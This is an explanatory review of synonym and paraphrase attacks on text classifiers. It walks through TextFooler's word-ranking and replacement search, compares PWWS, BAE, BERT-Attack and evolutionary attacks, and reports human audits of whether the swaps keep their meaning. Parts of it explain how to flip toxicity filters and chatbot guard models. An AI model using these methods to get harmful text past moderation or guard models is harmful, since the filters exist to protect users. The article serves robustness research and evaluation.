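# Synonym and Paraphrase Attacks on Text Classifiers in Toxicity Detection, Salary Prediction and Hiring

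## How a text classifier reads a sentence, and what counts as a small change

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label or score to a piece of text. Email providers use text classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and forums use them to flag toxic comments. Companies that run chatbots use guard models, which are classifiers that label a language model's input or output as safe or unsafe. Researchers have also tested models that evaluate résumés and classifiers that predict income from a written description of a person.

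A classifier sometimes gives different answers to two wordings of the same thing. A toxic comment may pass a filter once one adjective is replaced with a near-synonym. Some writers choose the synonym to get past the filter, while others use it by chance. Studies report very different failure rates, partly because they test different models and partly because they use different criteria for which texts should get the same answer and different ways of counting failures.

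### From word pieces to a label

Many of these classifiers are transformers, neural networks that compute a representation of each word from the words around it. A common starting point is BERT, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*). They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to guess the originals from the text on both sides. Anyone can turn the trained network into a classifier by adding one small layer and continuing training on labelled examples. This second round, called fine-tuning, took the researchers at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than current chatbots have.

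A tokenizer first cuts a comment into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which holds 30,000 pieces in BERT. A common word is usually one piece and a rare word several, so a familiar word and its unusual synonym can give the network quite different input. The model then looks up an embedding for each piece, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, and adds another list that encodes the piece's position in the text.

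These lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from all the other pieces into each piece's list, using weights that the model computes from the pieces themselves. The same word therefore ends up with different numbers in different sentences. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "die", whose final embeddings form separate clusters for the singular of "dice" and for the verb. Because of attention, replacing one word can also change the numbers for every other word in the text.

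The tokenizer puts a special marker in front of every text, and fine-tuning turns the marker's final list of numbers into a summary of the whole text. The added layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce one score per label. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

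Up to this point the output is a matter of degree. A threshold turns it into a decision, and with two labels the usual threshold is 0.5. Site operators can choose another. Discourse, which makes forum software, describes 0.7 as a reasonable lower limit for flagging posts with the "severe toxicity" score from Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service. (Perspective itself is about to disappear: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.)

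### One word across the threshold

An invented example shows how small a change can alter a label. It uses logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of the textbook. In the version here, each word has a weight. The model adds the weights to a constant, the bias, and converts the total z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose a toxicity classifier has a bias of −2.0 and weights of 0.3 for "your", −0.1 for "plan", 0 for "is", 1.9 for "foolish" and 1.7 for "silly".

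| Comment | Total z | Toxicity score | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your plan is foolish | 0.3 − 0.1 + 0 + 1.9 − 2.0 = 0.1 | 0.525 | toxic |
| Your plan is silly | 0.3 − 0.1 + 0 + 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.1 | 0.475 | not toxic |

Both weights may be reasonable. Perhaps "foolish" appeared in insults slightly more often than "silly" in the training data, and the gap of 0.2 accurately reflects that. The swap moved the score by only 0.05, but the label changed because the comment started so close to the threshold. If the comment had also contained "idiot", with a weight of 3.0, the same swap would have moved the score from 0.957 to 0.948 without changing the label. An attacker would then have needed sixteen swaps of that size, in a longer comment, to get below 0.5.

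With a linear model like this one, finding those swaps is easy. Each word contributes to the score separately, so the attacker picks the lowest-weighted synonym at each position and starts with the swaps that reduce the score most. In a transformer, attention makes the effect of one swap depend on the other words, so the attacker can't rely on choosing each swap separately. Two swaps that have no effect on their own may flip the label together.

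### How many versions a sentence has

To study such attacks, researchers have to fix in advance which changes they allow. The usual definition appears in Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*. Take a sentence X of L words, x₁ to x_L. Each word x has a synonym set S(x), which includes x itself. The attacker may replace at most R words, so the set of allowed versions is

A(X) = { X′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every i, and x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most R positions }.

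The attacker succeeds by finding one X′ in A(X) that the target model, the classifier under attack, labels differently from X. The defender has to show that no such X′ exists. A mathematical proof of this for a given text is called a certificate. Researchers have also applied certificates to gender words in salary prediction.

Trying every version of a sentence is impractical even for quite short sentences. If each of 20 words has five options (the original and four synonyms) and any number of words can be replaced, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A computer that classified a thousand versions a second would need about 3,000 years. Limiting R, the number of replacements, to at most four reduces the count to 1,316,401, which the same computer could classify in 22 minutes.

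Real texts are longer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed a change at every word of film reviews from IMDB and counted a median of 10³¹ versions per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), Yang, Huang and colleagues checked such reviews exhaustively against BERT, but only for up to three replacements. Where BERT withstood every version, the check took an average of 6,448 seconds (nearly two hours) per review. They also point out that finding the smallest change that flips a label is, in general, NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently.

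Attackers therefore search selectively. The software library *TextAttack* (2020) builds each attack from four parts: a goal (such as causing any wrong label or one particular label), a way of generating candidate changes, constraints that rule out bad candidates, and a search method that queries the model and keeps the most promising versions. TextFooler, a well-known attack on BERT, is one such combination. A failed search is weak evidence that no successful change exists, because the attack may not have tried the version that would work.

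All of this assumes that the synonym sets already exist. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes two main sources for them, thesauruses and neighbouring words in an embedding space. Synonyms from a thesaurus often don't match the sense in which the writer used the word. Embeddings can place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, though researchers can adjust the embeddings to push antonyms apart.

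The standard that a synonym must meet also varies. Ye and colleagues expect every allowed version to keep its meaning for a human reader. Jia and colleagues require only that the correct label stay the same, and one of their examples replaces "best" with "better" in a favourable film review. The change weakens the praise but leaves the review positive, so a sentiment classifier should still label it positive. A classifier that predicted star ratings could reasonably change its prediction.

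### Same meaning or equal treatment

Synonym substitution replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure. A paraphrase can rewrite the whole sentence, so a list of alternatives for each word can't cover every possible paraphrase. Researchers write paraphrases by hand or generate them with a language model, and they test a sample.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of two chatbot refusals that a guard model scored differently. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41 and was classified as unsafe. The two may not count as paraphrases, because only the second implies that the user asked for something dangerous. But both are harmless refusals, so a guard model that judges only the reply should pass both.

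A classifier is expected to give the same label after a synonym swap or paraphrase because the text still means the same thing. If the meaning has changed in a way that matters to the task, that expectation no longer applies, and the model may have been right to change its label.

Counterfactual substitution needs a different justification because it changes the meaning by replacing a word that marks a group, such as "male", with another, such as "female". Anyone who wants the answer to stay the same is relying on the view that, in fairness, a person's sex, religion or sexual orientation should make no difference to this particular decision. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, cite a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They call a classifier counterfactually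 fair if its scores for a text and each of its counterfactuals differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε.

Garg and colleagues exempt some pairs of sentences, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals, from the requirement of equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that scored the two alike would get at least one of them wrong. They concede that nobody can separate these pairs from the rest perfectly, because the distinction depends on the task and on the sensitivities of the people involved.

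This difference does not appear in the formal definition. A researcher can put "male" and "female" in one set S(x), and the counting and search then work exactly as they do for synonyms, but justifying the set requires different evidence. Researchers can more or less settle whether "silly" means the same as "foolish" in a given comment by asking enough readers. Whether an income predictor should ignore sex is not something a survey of word meanings can settle, especially if the classifier's purpose is to predict incomes as they are in a society where men and women earn different amounts.

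### The worst wording and the ordinary one

A change of wording is adversarial if someone chooses it because it alters the target model's answer. It is natural if it arises without that intention, from habit, dialect or redrafting. The same swap can be either. Replacing "foolish" with "silly" is adversarial if a troll tried six adjectives to find one that gets past the classifier, but natural if "silly" was the word that came to mind.

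A model can do very badly against adversarial word changes and still do well on random ones. Yang and colleagues measured both for BERT on IMDB reviews. Their search flipped the label of 89.9% of the reviews it attacked, replacing about 4.5 words on average in reviews that run to 215 words. They then drew 5,000 random versions of each of 1,000 reviews, replacing up to a quarter of the words with synonyms, which can mean dozens of changes. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT labeled more than nine in ten of the random versions correctly.

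These results are compatible because the sets are so large. The search tests whether a set contains any mislabelled version, while the average measures how often a random swap produces one. If the model mislabelled only one in a million versions of the 20-word sentence above, a random swap would almost never cause an error, but there would still be 95 million mislabelled versions for an attacker to find.

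The worst-case result matters when a spammer can resubmit a message until it passes, while the average is a better guide for a customer who writes one complaint. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) recommends reporting both, and running the worst-case test even where an attack is unlikely, because it may reveal weaknesses that random tests miss.

An average over random synonyms only roughly approximates natural changes in wording. Yang and colleagues liken a user's choice among synonyms to rolling a die, but people who share a dialect will keep making the same choices. If the model mishandles those choices, it will repeatedly fail the same people while its average over random swaps stays high.

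### Two ways of counting failures

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the search finds a change that produces the wrong label, but papers calculate it in different ways. Yang and colleagues attack only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of texts with a wrong label after the attack by the total number of texts in the dataset. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it.

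The choice of formula affects the result. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 720 of those. Yang and colleagues' method gives 720/900, or 80%. *TextDecepter* subtracts the accuracy after the attack (18%) from the accuracy before it (90%), which gives 72 percentage points. The formula in *LimeAttack* gives 82%, if the 100 texts the model initially misclassified stay misclassified. A gap of a few points between two published attacks may therefore come entirely from the formulas used.

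The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one reworded version receives a different label. Pinneri and Louizos use it for guard models, with a threshold of 0.5. It is easy to calculate because it doesn't require the correct labels. However, it measures consistency, not accuracy, so a guard model that labelled every text "safe" would have a label flip rate of zero.

The label flip rate also rises with the number of paraphrases tested per text. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, the same model would have a label flip rate of 5% with one paraphrase per text, 40% with ten, and 64% with twenty. Because the rate counts a text when at least one of its paraphrases flips the label, it measures the worst case over a small sample, even if the paraphrases are natural. Two label flip rates are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar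 numbers of paraphrases per text.

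## TextFooler: searching for a synonym that flips BERT's label

TextFooler is a program that rewrites a correctly classified text, one word at a time, until the classifier gets it wrong. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested it on BERT in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, when BERT was new and few people had attacked it. In an example from *TextAttack*, a BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the classifier rated the new sentence negative with 100% confidence.

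The attacker in this scenario has no access to the model's parameters or training data, but can submit as many texts as they like and see the model's confidence in each label for each text.

### The search, step by step

Jin and colleagues include this example from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, but the procedure is the same for BERT. They print only the first and last versions of the sentence, so the scores below and the order of the swaps are invented.

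The search starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word w in turn from the text X and records how the model's scores change. If F_Y is the score for the correct label Y, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), if the label stays Y;

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)], if the deletion changes the label to Z.

Suppose the model gives the full sentence a "negative" score of 0.80. Deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.45 and changes the label to positive, so the second line applies and the word's importance is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. Deleting "totally" lowers the score only to 0.72, so its importance is 0.08. Deleting "situations" lowers it to 0.74, so its importance is 0.06. When there are two labels, the second line counts the change twice, which moves words whose deletion flips the label to the top of the list. The program then drops stop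 words such as "the" and "in", leaving eight words that it may replace.

TextFooler next collects up to 50 candidate replacements for the top word. It takes them from an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms, and each candidate's cosine similarity to the original word must be above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two words' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) For "contrived", one candidate was "engineered".

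The program then filters the candidates in two steps. A part-of-speech tagger first removes those of the wrong grammatical type, such as a noun in place of an adjective. The program then compares the sentence before and after the swap using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold. The pseudocode compares the new sentence with the current, partly altered one, while the accompanying text refers to the original. Under the pseudocode's rule, small shifts in meaning could add up over many swaps.

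Finally, the program submits the sentence once with each remaining candidate swapped in. If any candidates flip the label, it picks the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word. In the invented numbers, "engineered" lowers the score to 0.58, "fully" (for "totally") to 0.53 and "circumstances" (for "situations") to 0.48, which makes the label positive. The real attack made the same three replacements. Since the search stops at the first flip, the LSTM must still have labelled the sentence negative after two of them.

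This is a greedy search: it takes the best option at each word and never goes back to revise an earlier choice.

### Results on BERT in 2020

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT for five classification tasks and attacked 1,000 test texts from each. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews. AG News has four topics, and the last dataset separates real news articles from fake ones. The flipped share in the table is calculated from the two accuracies and counts only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

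| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct texts flipped | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

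Similar percentages of changed words can mean very different numbers of edits. Changing 16.7% of an MR sentence means replacing about three words, while changing 11.7% of an average-length news article means replacing about a hundred, which is a lot for an attack that is supposed to be subtle.

BERT still did better than the models it was replacing. On the four datasets other than fake news, the LSTM and a convolutional network (which looks at short runs of words) both fell below 4% accuracy.

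The fake-news result also combines two kinds of attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. Someone spreading false stories needs the second kind, so the 19.3% figure overstates the danger they pose.

Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% when they used the ranking. The sentence-similarity filter mattered far less to the success rate: accuracy on IMDB was 13.6% with it and 11.2% without it. The filter blocked some absurd replacements, such as "diction" for "expressive", but allowed "affective". Other researchers later disputed how well the altered texts keep their meaning.

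The attack also depends on access to the target model. When Jin and colleagues tested the LSTM on altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, it classified 85.1% correctly, compared with 89.8% of unaltered reviews. An attacker who can't query the target and practises on a substitute would therefore lose most of the effect. A site can also make the attack harder by hiding its scores or limiting submissions, since an average IMDB review took more than a thousand queries.

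### Other sources of replacement words

*TextAttack* divides an attack into four parts: the goal, the transformation (the source of candidate changes), the constraints and the search. Later attacks changed one or more of these. A change to any of them, including looser constraints, can raise the success rate, so a higher rate doesn't by itself show that an attack has a better search.

PWWS, which appeared in the same summer as the first version of TextFooler, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also changed the order of replacement. For each word they compute its saliency S, the drop in the correct label's probability when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. They also find the synonym that lowers this probability most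 and call that drop ΔP. The word's rank depends on

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w).

TextFooler may start with an important word that has no useful synonym. PWWS ranks such a word low because its ΔP is small. ΔP usually affects the ranking more than saliency does. If saliencies lie between 0 and 1, their softmax weights differ by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), while one word's ΔP can easily be a hundred times another's.

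PWWS's ordering requires far fewer word changes than ordering by saliency alone. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS lowered accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words, while ordering by saliency alone lowered it to 9.64% and replaced 14.38%. On AG News, which has four topics, the same type of network's accuracy fell only from 90.56% to 56.72%. Ren and colleagues didn't test BERT. PWWS also swaps names for other names of the same type, such as one place for another, so some of its replacements aren't synonyms.

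WordNet and fixed embeddings suggest the same substitutes for a word in every context, so some don't fit the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), an embedding might suggest replacing "poor" with "broke". BAE instead hides the word and has BERT predict a replacement from the rest of the sentence, as in BERT's original training. This produces words that fit, such as "terrible", but it can also produce opposites, because "bad" fits "the food was good" as well as "good" does. BAE therefore checks part of speech and sentence similarity before accepting a replacement.

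When BAE could only replace words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. On MR, BAE left accuracy at 44.05% and TextFooler left it at 30.74%. Jin and colleagues had reported 11.5% for TextFooler on that dataset, so differences in settings matter a great deal. BAE overtook TextFooler once it could also insert words, which lowered MR accuracy to 19.21%. In one of the odd results, BERT labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive, but labelled it negative after the attack added "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant".

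*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also uses BERT to generate replacements but leaves the original word visible. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits equally well, but when BERT can see "cat", its other top predictions for that position tend to stay closer in meaning. Leaving the words visible also lets BERT produce candidates for every position in one pass, while BAE needs a new pass for each word. For sentiment tasks, *BERT-ATTACK* uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

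On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of words, using 454 queries. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of words, using 1,134 queries. The gap between the attacks is widest on fake news, where BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 15.5% by changing only 1.1% of words, or about ten per article. The BERT-Attack paper suggests that classifiers of long texts rely on only a few words, so an attack that finds those words needs to change little else.

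### Searching with a population of texts

PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack all keep a greedy search, which can miss pairs of swaps that work only together. One remedy is beam search, which carries forward several of the best partial versions instead of one. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) combined it with word deletions in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* and reported a success rate above 99% on misinformation classifiers, including BERT and an adversarially trained version of its close relative RoBERTa.

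Evolutionary search maintains a population of altered texts. In each generation, it favours the texts that bring the model closest to a wrong label, combines changes from pairs of them, and adds random new changes. Alzantot and colleagues introduced such an attack in 2018. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it needed 6,137 queries per Yelp review, against 743 for TextFooler, and reduced BERT's accuracy to 31.0%, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.6%.

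*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) revives the idea in an attack called GAversary. It stores each text as a list of changes, such as "apples" at position two and "highly" at position four. To add a change, it picks a word at random, looks at up to four words on either side, finds words whose embeddings suit that context, and keeps the one that changes the model's prediction most. When it combines two lists, each change has a 50% chance of passing to the new text.

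GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.24% to 19.51%. BAE lowered it to 36.49%, and A2T, another word-substitution attack, to 59.76%. On AG News, GAversary lowered accuracy from 95.14% to 73.17%, and BAE lowered it to 81.55%. GAversary needed about twice as many queries as BAE, but far fewer than the 2018 attack.

The evolutionary search probably doesn't account for all of GAversary's success. GAversary has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity constraint, and on MR it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with BAE's 13.7%. A greedy search without those constraints might have done as well, but Singh and colleagues didn't test one. They also left out TextFooler, whose published figures on both datasets are lower (11.5% and 12.5%), although those come from a separately trained BERT and, on AG News, from changing more words. The study also provides little evidence about current classifiers,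 because BERT was the newest model they attacked.

The table sets out the parts of each attack. All of them leave stop words alone.

| Attack | Replacements come from | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | synonym-adjusted embeddings | embedding distance, share of words changed, fluency | evolutionary |
| PWWS | WordNet, plus names of the same type | none beyond the synonym list | greedy, by saliency and effect |
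| TextFooler | synonym-adjusted embeddings | embedding distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, by effect of deletion |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, by effect of deletion |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses with the word visible | sentence similarity, number of words changed | greedy, by effect of hiding the word |
| GAversary | embeddings that suit the context | none on grammar or similarity | evolutionary |

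### Why many weak words add up

The success of such different methods suggests that the weakness lies in the classifiers rather than in any one search method. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) offer a statistical explanation in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. A language has many words, and most appear only a few times in any training set, so some will appear more often under one label by chance. If "definitely" appears in more positive reviews than "certainly", a model will learn to treat it as slightly positive, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

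Their model has two labels. Each text is a set of independent draws from a vocabulary, as if someone pulled words from a bag. A few words are informative, meaning that they really are more common under one label. The rest are equally common under both. Kuleshov and colleagues call an uninformative word spurious if, in the training data, the logarithm of the ratio between its two observed frequencies exceeds a threshold γ. With V uninformative words, each with a probability of at most p, and D words of training text, the expected number of spurious words is at least

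V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose there are 20,000 uninformative words, each making up one in 100,000 words of text. In a training set of a million words, each appears about ten times. Let γ be 0.5, so a spurious word looks at least 1.65 times as common under one label as under the other. Then σ is about 0.32, and the formula gives at least 1,100 spurious words. With ten times as much text, σ falls to 0.1 and the guaranteed number is practically zero. More data therefore helps with words of a given rarity, although a larger collection also adds new rare words.

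A single spurious word seldom changes a label. The attacker needs T swaps whose combined effect outweighs the informative words, and the larger T is, the less each swap has to contribute. Let n be the number of uninformative words in the text, and φ the probability that none of a word's synonyms has enough chance weight to contribute its part. The attack then succeeds with a probability of at least

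Σ C(n, t) (1 − φ)^t φ^(n−t), summed from t = T to n,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t words out of n. This is the probability that at least T of the n words have a useful synonym. If a text has 90 uninformative words, only one in ten has such a synonym, and five swaps are enough, the probability is about 95%.

The argument depends on the assumption that a spurious word raises the wrong label's score by at least γ. This is true by construction for naive Bayes, which adds up a learned weight for each word, but Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume it for neural networks. Their bag-of-words model also leaves out attention.

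The theory also doesn't quite describe what TextFooler does. It explains how an attacker can succeed by swapping words that carry no real information, but TextFooler starts with the words that matter most to the model, such as "contrived", which is real evidence of a bad review. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can succeed for other reasons, including words with several senses, such as "awfully", which appears in both "awfully bad" and "awfully great deal".

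Their experiments support the broader claim that the problem isn't peculiar to neural networks or to loose synonyms. Naive Bayes's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 88.01% to 44.50% under attack, but only to 86.8% under random changes. They also attacked classifiers that recognise genes in mouse DNA. Several three-letter units of DNA can encode the same amino acid, so an attacker can exchange them without changing the resulting protein. The attack reduced an LSTM's accuracy on that task from 94.6% to 8.9%.

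### Newer and larger models

TextFooler and BAE still work on more recent transformers. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on five adversarially trained models that classify the sentiment of Bangla texts. On average, TextFooler flipped 32.1% of the correct answers and BAE flipped 54.2%. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts with MuRIL, a model trained on many Indian languages, but on 64.2% with BanglishBERT, which specialises in Bangla. The study has no figures for the same models before adversarial training and no human check of the altered texts.

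Evidence on large language models as classifiers is more limited. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded in 93.75% of its attacks on BERT, while no attacks succeeded on RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a Google model that generates text. None of these models is large by current standards, and the 0% success rates are weak evidence of robustness. The RoBERTa result comes from seven attacked texts, and if the true success rate were 35%, all seven attacks would still fail about one time in twenty. BERT classified only 48% of texts correctly before the attack, in a task with two labels, which suggests it wasn't properly fine-tuned.

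TextFooler needs scores to rank words, which is a problem when a language model returns only a label. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares several word-substitution attacks suited to such models. One, SSPAttack, replaces many words at once until the label is wrong, then restores as many of the originals as it can while the label stays wrong. Another has the language model itself rewrite the text with synonyms and submits the result, up to twenty times.

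Using a larger model doesn't seem to be enough to prevent these attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) covers several classification tasks, model families and types of attack, so its results are not specific to synonyms. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Larger models learned from fewer examples in adversarial training, but at every size tested, attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did.

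## Checking whether the replacement words mean the same

The success rates in the previous section depend on automatic filters that judge whether a text has kept its meaning. The attacks' designers also asked people to check some results, but only a few people per attack. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counts two for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and six for PWWS. Larger audits found that most of the replacement words are not synonyms. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because a text can lose its exact meaning and still deserve its original label.

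### "Private" and "confidential"

TextFooler takes candidate replacements from a word's neighbours in an embedding space, and many of these fit a different sense of the word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", where "private" means not belonging to a government. The word's 30 nearest neighbours include "confidential", "undercover" and "soldier", which fit other senses. TextFooler chose "privy", and after several more swaps the headline began "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

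These errors arise because this kind of embedding uses one list of numbers for all of a word's senses. Suppose the list had only two numbers, one for "not run by the state" and one for "secret". "Private" might be (0.6, 0.8), "commercial" (1, 0) and "confidential" (0, 1). The cosine similarity of "private" is 0.8 to "confidential" and 0.6 to "commercial". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore exclude "commercial", which fits the headline, and keep "confidential", which doesn't.

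A thesaurus can cause the same problem. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS takes replacements from all of a word's groups. WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" under "recommend", for instance, but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". In one real attack, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

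### How readers rated the replacements

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, using AG News and short Yelp reviews. They took 100 pairs of original and replacement words from each attack and asked ten people per pair whether the swap would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They also showed 100 replacements per attack in short text fragments, with five people rating each. People answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and a replacement counted as valid if its average was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

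| Attack | Valid as a word pair | Valid in context | Estimated share of altered texts with only valid replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% | slightly less than TextFooler |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS did worse in context because its replacements are often synonyms for a different sense of the original word. BERT's replacements fit the sentence but often change its meaning, and they did badly with or without context.

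Raters' answers depend on how the question is worded. In a trial run, many raters agreed that "bad" could replace "good", so Hauser and colleagues added a warning that fitting the same context wasn't enough. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. This may be one reason the papers that introduced the attacks reported better ratings.

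The last column of the table is an estimate, because the raters never saw a whole altered text. Let q be the share of replacements that are valid in context and p(i) the share of successful attacks that replace i words. If every replacement has to be valid, and each is valid independently of the others, the share of valid texts is

Σ p(i) × qⁱ, summed over all i.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. Most of its altered texts contain at least three replacements, and about 4% of all its altered texts are expected to be valid. The results for the four attacks give the paper's main finding, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

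Hauser and colleagues think the estimate is generous, because a reader who accepts each change separately may still reject them in combination. The estimate could also be too harsh, because valid replacements may cluster in texts that contain more words with real synonyms. Even in the extreme case, where every text had the same number of replacements and those in each text were either all valid or all invalid, only 24% of TextFooler's texts would pass.

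### Kinds of invalid replacement

Chiang and Lee classified replacements automatically, without human raters. They used a program to predict the sense of the original word in its sentence, then used WordNet to determine how the replacement was related to the word in that sense. The table shows their results for attacks on BERT with AG News. TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler, with stricter filters.

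| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the same word | Antonym | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| TFAdjusted | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 42.9% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 20.2% and 75.4% for the two kinds of synonym in PWWS.)

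Chiang and Lee count only synonyms in the right sense as valid. They consider other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", mostly ungrammatical, and they treat nearly everything in the last column as unrelated to the original word. This is probably too strict for the last column, which probably includes many near-synonyms that WordNet doesn't list, since Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements in context. For PWWS, the WordNet check and the human ratings roughly agree.

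Many of the replacements are also rare words. Hauser and colleagues report that on AG News, the median word TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted appeared 18 times. This fits Kuleshov and colleagues' explanation that rare words pick up misleading associations by chance.

### Why similarity filters miss them

Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity between words separates synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad replacement. Their measure is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, which the designers of the embeddings had placed far apart, and at least 0.90 against random words. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because "voted" is closer to "vote" than most true synonyms are.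 Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word form, which explains why they make up 43% of TFAdjusted's replacements.

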